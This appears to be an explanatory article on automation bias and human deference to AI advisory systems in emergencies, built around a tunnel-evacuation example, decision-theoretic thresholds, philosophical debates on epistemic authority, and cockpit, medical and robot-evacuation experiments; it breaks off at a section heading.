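# Human deference to linked AI advisory systems in crisis decisions

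## What it means to defer to an automated adviser

A person defers to an automated adviser when they let its output settle a decision that is formally theirs. Pilots, doctors, dispatchers and military officers all work with such advisers, and in an emergency they may have only seconds to choose between the recommendation and their own judgment. They sometimes follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them, and sometimes reject advice that is right. Psychologists and engineers have studied both mistakes since the 1990s, first with cockpit automation and more recently with artificial intelligence. The problem becomes harder when organisations link several advisory systems, so that one uses another's output or all draw on the same data.

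An advisory system is software that recommends, warns, ranks or summarises but leaves the formal decision to a person. Suppose an operator monitors a long road tunnel with software that reads heat sensors along the roof, sounds an alarm when it detects a fire and recommends an evacuation route. The operator also has cameras and carbon monoxide gauges, and only she can order an evacuation. If the software recommends the north exit and she sends drivers there even though the north camera shows thick smoke, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. She would make one if a fire started beneath a broken sensor and she did nothing about a rising carbon monoxide reading because no alarm had sounded.

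Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated the two habits behind these errors. Compliance is acting when the system warns, and reliance is holding back while it is silent. Neither is a fault in itself. An operator who starts the evacuation at the first alarm complies, and one who leaves the cameras unwatched on a quiet night relies, and with a good system both save time. But strong compliance exposes her to commission errors and strong reliance to omission errors. (Many authors also use "over-reliance" loosely, for too much dependence of either kind.)

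Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its reliability warrants, and discounting evidence against it. If the north camera were broken, the operator who sent drivers north would be wrong but not biased, because nothing within her reach contradicted the advice. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count evidence only if someone trained for the role could recognise it as contradictory. A reading on a screen does not count if the workload leaves no chance to find it. They call the bias weak when the person never checks such evidence and strong when the person knows of it and follows the system anyway. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting algorithmic advice that is at least as reliable as the alternative.

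Calibrated trust lies between the two. It rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the case at hand, which can be hard to judge. The tunnel software may have been right in nearly every past fire, but if a crew has disconnected the northern sensors for maintenance, its record elsewhere is weak evidence about the north exit tonight. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

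### Agreement, obedience and delegation

A person can follow a machine's recommendation without deferring to it. Jovchevski and his co-authors define epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own "simply because it comes from that agent". The useful test is to ask what the person would have done without the advice. If the tunnel operator studied the cameras and chose the south exit before the software recommended it, the two merely agree. An observer in the control room would see the same order given whether the operator agreed with the software or deferred to it.

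Obedience is different because an operator whose manual requires her to follow the recommended route may do so while believing it is wrong. The mistake then lies with whoever wrote the manual. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue similarly that when armed forces' procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm beyond its accuracy, the cause of a bad result is organisational, and no individual need be biased. The distinction is less clear when the pressure is weaker than a rule. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Training on the limits of algorithms would not change that incentive.

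In delegation, the machine acts by itself. If the tunnel software opens the exits and starts the fans without asking, the operator has no advice to defer to. People can also delegate informally. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes users who give a system more responsibility than its designers intended. An operator who approves every recommendation unread has delegated informally, even though the decision is still formally theirs.

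### Measuring deference

The simplest measure of deference is the switch rate, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used it in an aircraft-identification task. Participants had ten or seven seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

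Recording people's judgments before they see the AI's advice has the great strength of separating deference from agreement. But it makes the task unlike work in most control rooms, where the recommendation arrives before the operator has formed a view. Switching to the AI's advice may also improve a judgment. In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and his co-authors, 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance and adopted AI advice against their own first assessment 67 times. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and overturned a correct one in 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses the established term "negative consultations" for harmful switches and treats their frequency as a cleaner measure of automation bias than the frequency of all switches.

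For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the tunnel operator first guesses that 40 people are inside, the software estimates 100, and she settles on 85. She has moved 45 of the 60 steps towards the advice, so the weight is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it fully. The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is then zero, and it gives erratic values when the two are close. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the members ignore the advice and half adopt it fully scores 0.5, the same as a group in which everyone moves halfway. The weight doesn't measure whether the movement was wise, which depends on how accurate the adviser was. Many emergency choices, such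 as whether drivers should go north or south, also have no halfway point.

The third measure, the error rate when the advice is wrong, comes closest to what safety engineers worry about. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task: they tracked a target, reported positions on a map and watched gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always accurate. Six of the aid's recommendations contradicted the instruments. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these; 23.1% followed all six, and one student followed none.

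The study measured omission errors by comparing students who had the aid with the other half, who did not. This comparison was needed because people sometimes miss a gauge even without an aid. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

This measure leaves out the aid's benefit. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly about 89 times, compared with about 84 for those without it. A researcher who looked only at the trials with wrong advice would conclude that the aid was harmful. Skitka's questionnaire also shows that stated trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Her students estimated the aid's accuracy at roughly 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed its wrong advice.

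An error rate also depends on which trials are counted. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of the trials analysed, but those included trials in which the advice was correct and this error was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the figure was 18.2%. Their count of algorithm aversion may have a similar problem. They describe keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 1,592 trials in the public sample nearly match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, about 45% of 3,510. If the filter was not applied, some people whom the study counts as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

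### What makes a decision a crisis decision

A crisis decision combines high stakes, little time, incomplete information and an outcome that is hard to reverse. The tunnel evacuation qualifies because lives depend on it, the smoke is spreading, one sensor is dead, and nobody can call the drivers back once they have walked into the wrong exit.

A crisis decision involves both high stakes and little time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recounts the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials believed the software despite substantial contrary evidence. The harm was grave, but prosecutors had ample time to examine the accounts, so a remedy that depends on slow checking could have worked there, though it may be useless to someone who has forty seconds to decide.

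Short deadlines also complicate the definition of automation bias. Jovchevski and his co-authors exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, because the operator had no practical way to reach the contrary evidence. This is fair to the operator, but applied strictly it excludes many of the worst crisis errors, which happen when people cannot reach the evidence. Deference is the wider and safer term for such cases, since it describes what happened without yet assigning fault.

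Experiments only partly reproduce these conditions. The aircraft study included time pressure and, in its harder rounds, hidden features, but wrong answers had no consequences for anyone, and Skitka's participants were students earning course credit.

### From cockpit aids to language models

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. It appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. *Stuck on Suggestions* instead credits the concept to a work by Mosier and Skitka that it dates to 2018. By 1996, flight computers had begun to diagnose malfunctions and recommend responses as well as steer, and the researchers wanted to know whether crews still checked their instruments. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors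 that arise when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information.

Parasuraman and Riley had proposed a broader classification in 1997. They distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, which is over-reliance; its disuse, which is neglect; and its abuse, which is automating a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. They put part of the responsibility on designers and managers.

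Researchers later disagreed about what causes the bias. The cockpit group thought people were mainly saving mental effort, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review, attributed the bias to excessive trust. The cause matters in practice because prompts to check the instruments may help someone who has stopped looking, but will do little for someone who looks and still believes the machine.

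The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts, keeps the core of the older idea, that people rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It distinguishes evidence on non-AI automation, in aviation and monitoring tasks, from evidence on AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. It also notes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

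The two bodies of evidence are worth keeping apart. A fixed-rule alarm compares a measurement with a threshold, so the same reading always gives the same result. The tunnel alarm, for example, sounds only above a set temperature. Engineers can count its false alarms and misses, and operators can learn both rates. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The alarm also gives no explanation, so the operator has to look at a camera or a gauge to find out why it sounded.

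A language model, a program that composes answers using patterns learned from vast amounts of text, can supply the argument for its recommendation. Given the sensor readings and the radio traffic, it might write that the fire is in the southern half, that the fans have blown smoke northwards, and that the north exit is therefore safe. This answer explains away the only evidence against the recommendation. It may be correct, but it may also be a fluent mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe that current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures.

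Whether explanations help depends on how easily the person can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, summarises earlier research on human users, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The tunnel operator can quickly check the model's explanation if a dial shows which way the fans are blowing, but if she has to telephone an engineer, the explanation only makes the recommendation more persuasive. The same summary reports that fluent assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. That finding comes from office-type knowledge work, so applying it to emergencies is only a reasonable guess.

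Omission errors are also harder to notice when the adviser is a language model. An operator can tell when an alarm is silent, and can train herself to glance at the gauges while it is. But when a language model summarises twenty emergency calls and leaves out the one from the driver trapped at the north exit, nothing in the summary shows that a call is missing.

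## When following the machine is the right decision

Whether someone deferred too much or too little depends on the information available when they chose, not on the outcome. An operator who evacuates a tunnel on a false alarm may still have chosen well, if the alarm made a fire likely enough to justify the disruption. For a simple choice between acting and waiting, decision theory provides a standard for judging this.

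### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability of a fire, given everything the tunnel operator knows. If she evacuates and there is no fire, she has imposed a needless cost, C, in stopped traffic and perhaps a collision on the way out. If she waits and there is a fire, the loss is L. Evacuating therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. She should act when waiting is the more expensive of the two:

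pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L)

If a missed fire is 50 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. She should therefore clear the tunnel on a 3% chance of fire, even though there is probably no fire. The threshold rises when the action is itself dangerous. If a needless response is as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 50%. It is higher still when a mistaken response could start a war, as it could have when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false missile warning in 1983.

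By this standard, a person defers too much when they act on advice even though the available evidence puts p below the threshold, and too little when they refuse to act even though p is above it.

### One alarm and one clear camera

Suppose the tunnel's alarm detects 95% of fires and also sounds on 2% of the occasions when there is no fire. On a quiet night, the chance of a fire at any given check is 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 such checks there will be 100 fires, and the alarm will catch 95 of them. There will also be 99,900 checks without a fire, and the alarm will sound in 1,998 of those. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, so an alarm raises p to about 4.5%. (The 2% is easy to misread. It is the share of fire-free checks that set off the alarm, whereas the share of alarms that are false is 95%.)

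The operator should still evacuate, because the 4.5% chance of a fire is above the 2% threshold. If she evacuates at all 2,093 alarms, 1,998 of the evacuations will be needless, but she will avoid 95 losses that are each 50 times as bad, equivalent to 4,750 needless evacuations. But if a missed fire were only 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the threshold would be 4.8% and she should leave the tunnel open.

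Now suppose she looks at the camera nearest the reported fire and sees clear air. This doesn't rule out a fire, since the smoke may not have reached the camera yet, but say a clear picture is ten times more likely when there is no fire. Before she looked, the odds of a fire were 95 to 1,998. The clear picture divides them by ten, to 9.5 to 1,998, and p falls to about 0.5%, so she should now keep the tunnel open.

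On another night, a lorry has just crashed inside, and one such crash in 50 leads to a fire. The same alarm now raises the probability of a fire to 49%. The same clear picture lowers it only to about 9%, so she should evacuate despite what she sees.

| | Quiet night | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fire before the alarm | 0.1% | 2% |
| After the alarm | 4.5% | 49% |
| After the alarm and a clear picture | 0.5% | 9% |
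| Right decision | Keep the tunnel open | Evacuate |
| Strength of contrary evidence needed to overturn the alarm | 2.4 times likelier without a fire | 48 times likelier without a fire |

Common sense counts as evidence in this calculation, but it must be stronger to justify overriding the alarm in a crisis. Fairly weak contrary evidence is enough on the quiet night, while after the crash it has to be about twenty times as strong. Over many quiet nights, an operator may correctly learn that the camera is a better guide than the alarm, but that lesson will mislead her on the night of the crash.

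The same calculations justify relying a good deal on the alarm's silence. When the alarm stays quiet, the chance of a fire drops to about 1 in 20,000 on an ordinary night and to about 1 in 960 after the crash, both far below the threshold. Not checking the cameras then isn't bias unless something else has raised the risk.

Real operators rarely know these numbers, and the multiplication is valid only if the camera and the alarm go wrong for different reasons. A second alarm wired to the same sensors would add almost no information. People also change their behaviour after many false alarms, even when following every one would be correct. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model, which is closely related to the threshold rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this change in behaviour to the model by making users' compliance depend on the false-alarm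 rate. The best threshold for issuing a warning then depends partly on how many false alarms its audience will tolerate.

### The case for following by default

No operator does this arithmetic in forty seconds, so in practice operators either follow the software as a rule or judge each case afresh. A century of research on prediction supports following a rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl assembled the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts' informal judgments with formulas that used the same information.

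Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells an early example from the Illinois parole board. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Of the men he predicted would keep to their parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those he predicted would break it, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist roughly matched the formula on one kind of prediction, but neither matched it on both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every prisoner.

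Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Recht, Grove and colleagues (2000) compared 136 predictions and found that formulas were better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in their most stringent sample, though the gain varied with the type of prediction and the information available. These reviews support a presumption in favour of tested statistical aids, but they concern fairly simple formulas and mostly unhurried decisions. They contain no evidence about language models and little about emergencies.

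Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable once people agree to judge predictions by their average success. Sort all past cases into groups with identical data, x. Let q be the share of a group in which the event occurred, and let S(a, 1) and S(a, 0) be the penalties for giving answer a when the event does and does not occur. The average penalty within the group is

q × S(a, 1) + (1 − q) × S(a, 0)

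This expression contains only q and the penalties, so the best answer for the group depends only on them. If the penalties are L for a missed event and C for a needless action, the best policy is to act whenever q exceeds C/(C + L), which is the same as the operator's threshold. An expert who treats two cases with identical data differently can only do worse on average, unless she has information that the data leave out. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines in advance which method performs best.

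His argument depends on conditions that may not hold in a crisis. The possible outcomes must be few, the data must be machine-readable, and the future must resemble the past. Statistical rules also become less accurate over time. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. Similarly, a tunnel alarm tested on petrol cars may perform differently in a fire among electric ones. When a fire behaves like nothing in the records, human judgement is not automatically better, because an operator whose instincts come from the same past fires has no relevant experience to draw on either.

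People also tend to see exceptions where there are none. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) recounts experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75% of trials. Humans choose green in about 75% of trials, as if they could tell when red was coming. If the flashes are random, the humans' strategy is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). An operator who occasionally overrides a good alarm because the situation feels different loses accuracy in the same way.

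### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception to following statistical predictions. Suppose an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero, because the fact is decisive and the table does not include it. To bring 90% down to 1%, a piece of evidence must be almost 900 times more likely if he stays at home than if he goes. A broken leg is plausibly that strong as evidence, but a feeling that he looked tired on Thursday is not.

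The tunnel operator's knowledge that a crew has disconnected the northern sensors plays the same role, although it concerns the software and not the fire. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a similar case. A loan officer judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy, but an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with such incomes, yet he defers because the system has generally served him well.

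Jovchevski and his co-authors use the loan officer's case to answer a sceptic who says that people who follow a machine against their own judgment are often rational, since they have good reason to doubt themselves. They accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot check in reasonable time. The loan officer's deference isn't justified in this way, because he knows why the score is unreliable for this applicant, and his self-doubt doesn't make it more reliable. This seems right, but they add that the decision looks biased if it "proves to be incorrect". That condition is unnecessary, because the officer would have reasoned just as badly if the applicant had later defaulted.

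Permission to override a formula because of a "broken leg", a decisive fact it leaves out, is easy to abuse, since people who distrust a formula can easily believe they have found one. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if the formula still does better. "Always," he wrote, "the actuary will have the final word." This is practical for daily decisions and probably underused, but it works poorly for an operator who may face one serious fire in her career. Drills and minor incidents can show whether her overrides tend to be sound, but only if they resemble the emergency. Even an accurate record from quiet nights would overstate how often she should override the system after the crash in the tunnel.

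### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Some philosophers defend a stricter kind of deference, in which a person who recognises a better judge stops consulting their own evidence on the question. The idea comes from Joseph Raz's theory of legal and political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for and against the action. A late driver at a red light, for example, does not weigh her lateness against the law. According to McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), Raz thinks an authority normally earns this position when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski extended the theory from action to belief. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

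Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software picks the right exit in 90 of 100 incidents, the operator alone would pick it in 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 incidents, and the software will be right in 27 of those. If she always follows it, she will be right in 90 incidents. If she sides with her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right in 80. Giving the software extra weight but not the final say therefore seems only to lower her accuracy towards what she would achieve alone.

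Lackey replies that full deference should instead be compared with following an authority except when one is certain that it is mistaken. If the operator overrides the software in only five of the 34 disagreements and is right in four, she scores 93, which is higher than if she always followed it. To identify those five incidents, she must keep considering her own evidence. Lackey adds that even if always following were the best policy, the authority's word could outweigh the person's other reasons without replacing them.

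Lackey also asks how someone who has set aside all her own reasons could recognise absurd advice. Zagzebski's example is a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than her belief that the physician is a good guide, and so stops treating the physician as an authority. Lackey thinks this patient is still weighing the advice against her own reasons. Her objection is even stronger when two authorities disagree, because a person who may not weigh their statements against each other or against her own knowledge has no basis for choosing between them.

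In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) holds that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind, now and in the future. She grants that such reflection sometimes gives no clear answer. It is also slow, so it is a poor guide for someone with forty seconds to decide.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers a more workable defence of replacement. He argues that an expert's judgment displaces the layperson's reasons only within the expert's own field. The operator could therefore still use the maintenance log, which is not a reading of the fire. Grundmann concedes that she would sometimes have to accept advice that seems obviously false to her, but he thinks this is a minor drawback because such advice is sometimes true. For example, if someone lengthens a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it will hang about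 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people's intuition puts the gap near zero, so it is no help in judging the correct answer.

Weighing the machine's advice against one's own reasons can fail because the person doing the weighing may be biased. Lackey acknowledges this worry, citing Paulina Sliwa's remark that someone who fears her judgment is biased cannot count on further deliberation to be less so. An operator who wants the alarm to be false, because evacuations are embarrassing, will think the camera image is clearer than it is. But replacing one's own reasons with the machine's advice is troubling even when the two agree, as *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues against Zagzebski. An operator who has read her gauges correctly would have to discard those readings and rely only on the software's agreement. In *To Preempt or Not to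 Preempt*, Lackey rejects both always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's.

Whether an operator should defer to an advisory system depends largely on what evidence the system has already used. Grundmann assumes that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever the layperson has. If the tunnel software analyses the camera pictures better than the operator can, she counts the same evidence twice when she discounts its warning because the picture looks clear to her. A heat alarm doesn't use the pictures, so by following the replacement view she would discard information that the alarm hasn't taken into account, and on the quiet night she would reach the wrong answer.

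The dispute is also mainly about belief, while an emergency requires action. McMyler points out that Raz's authorities issue directives, and doubts that holding a belief can give anyone authority over others. A standing order to evacuate at every alarm would replace the operator's reasons for acting but not her beliefs, so she could keep watching the cameras. Lackey warns that people who rely wholly on an authority stop gathering evidence, and have nothing to fall back on if they later lose faith in it. In a tunnel, the operator may lose faith in the system halfway through the evacuation, when smoke fills the north camera's view.

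## Following advice against visible evidence

Suppose the tunnel operator sends drivers towards smoke that her own camera shows. Her order could reflect either weak automation bias, where she never looked at the camera, or strong automation bias, where she saw the smoke and followed the software anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues link the weak form to the habit of saving mental effort and the strong form to excessive trust. They blame the operator for negligence in the weak case, and in the strong case for giving the software more authority than its performance justified.

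The strong form covers everyone from someone who only notices the contrary evidence to someone who weighs it and reaches a different conclusion before following the advice. To classify a case, a researcher has to know what the person looked at or what they thought before the advice arrived, but many experiments record neither.

In a study that Jovchevski and his co-authors describe, Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs with a simulated computer system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with working without the aid. One reason was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake, which is fairly easy to classify as weak automation bias.

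Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) come closer to the strong form. Their participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate in a trust game. Among those who judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already formed a firm view of the evidence. Even so, more than half did not follow the AI's advice, and a trust game is very different from an emergency.

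### The wrong engine

The best-known cockpit result comes from a 1992 experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani that simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. The automation can therefore explain only the difference of 50 percentage points. Jovchevski and colleagues give no sample size, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are. It is also unclear whether the pilots had read the other indicators, so the result could show either form of the bias.

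Pilots may later misremember what their instruments showed. In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning might sincerely recall other signs of a fire, and an investigator who relied on that account would wrongly conclude that the instruments had agreed with the warning.

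Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots with evidence that is harder to overlook. An aid told the pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or on the tailplane. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, mainly because they followed it when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. Strong bias is more plausible here because pilots can hardly avoid feeling the aircraft move, whereas they can fail to read a gauge, though they may not have recognised what the movement meant.

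### Gauges that were always right

In the flight task in Skitka's NASA report, the 40 students with an automated aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations. Doubts about the instruments can't explain this, because all 40 correctly recalled afterwards that their gauges and map were always accurate. This appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, because Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the same design with 80 students in two groups.

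The gauges were on the screen throughout, but the students also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, so they may have had no attention to spare for checking the aid. This weak bias, in which people follow an aid without checking it, is likely but unproven because Skitka did not track the students' eyes.

Another experiment in the report had 48 students do the task alone and 96 do it in pairs, with both members of each pair sharing responsibility for monitoring the instruments. Participants followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong recommendations, and having a second person made no significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation didn't help either.

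Skitka then tried to distinguish failing to check the evidence against a computer's advice from seeing that evidence and discounting it. She gave students written scenarios that described both the advice and the conflicting evidence, and stated how reliable each was. In one scenario, based on the 1992 simulation, a computer reported that engine 1 was on fire while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each source could be right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. Seventy students made 18 choices each, and Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the group had no preference for the computer. Scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

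Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they don't look at the other evidence. Her results support this only in part. A student who reads that the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90% can choose the larger number, but a real operator has to estimate both numbers herself, and excessive trust in the computer would distort her estimates. In the aircraft scenario, the students' scores also clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

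The car and reactor scenarios suggested another explanation for commission errors. When only one source called for action, students tended to follow it, whichever it was. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the flight task, the wrong recommendation was usually to act, while the gauges indicated that no action was needed. Some of those errors may therefore have come from a preference for acting rather than trust in the computer.

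This preference can be the right policy, although Skitka treats it as a bias. Suppose a reactor is as likely to be overheating as not. A source that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and an independent source that is right 90% of the time reports no problem. The odds of overheating are then 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or a probability of about 31%. If overheating could cause a radiation leak far worse than a needless shutdown, the supervisor should shut the reactor down even though the more reliable source reports no problem.

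### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked before they followed wrong advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see from the computer's log which readings each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

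The first experiment had 56 participants, including a group without an aid. Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every one and still followed the aid, even though the readings plainly contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no extra time, which suggests that they looked at the numbers without taking them in.

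The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea more directly. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

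Strong automation bias was therefore very rare in this experiment, with one clear case in 88. The four students who looked at the evidence but didn't take it in don't fit well as cases of either weak or strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak bias as a failure to attempt verification, and these students did attempt it. They also seem not to have known that anything was wrong, so their bias was not clearly strong. An operator can make the same mistake by glancing at the north camera out of habit and registering only that she has checked it.

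The experiment may understate how common strong bias is elsewhere. The students had trained on the system over two earlier sessions, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, so anyone who took in the readings had little reason to doubt them. Evidence in real emergencies is often less clear.

### The robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged an emergency in a building. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half of the 26 participants in the main experiment saw it navigate badly. In some runs it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

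The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights and white arms for pointing. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed it, including those who had just watched it get lost.

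This result is striking partly because people leaving a building sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits in favour of the entrance they know. But following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, and the robot pointed to a real exit. The only evidence against the robot was its poor performance a few minutes earlier, which was a reason to be wary but didn't show that that exit was unsafe. The main experiment therefore shows that participants gave the robot's record little weight in choosing an exit, not that they followed the robot against what they could see.

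The follow-up trials come closer to this situation. For several participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another condition, it pointed to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Robinette and colleagues report that most people in the dark-room trial did not leave by the safe way they had come in. That majority would include anyone who stood still and waited, so most may not have entered the room. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, some followed the robot's directions. They could see the darkness and the furniture, so their behaviour is the study's best evidence of strong bias. The groups were small, however. The institute counts 42 volunteers in total, so the follow-up conditions had at most 16 between them.

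The volunteers may never have believed there was a fire. They had signed up for a study, and people who think an alarm is part of the procedure risk nothing by going where the robot points. They may also have been obeying the experimenters, who had asked them at the start to follow the robot. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", but deference to the robot is hard to distinguish from obedience to the people who had provided it.

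Some of the evidence counts against this objection. The researchers concealed the purpose of the study, and the participants faced realistic smoke and an alarm. Participants also questioned the robot's directions when it made obvious errors during the emergency. People who were only obeying orders would have had less reason to do so. In simulation-based research without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. If volunteers do whatever an experimenter seems to want, they should have followed the robot there too. This comparison is only suggestive, because a computer simulation differs from a smoky hallway in more than the sense of danger. Telling half the participants at the start that they were free to ignore the robot would have tested obedience more directly.

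### A red bar beside the patient's data

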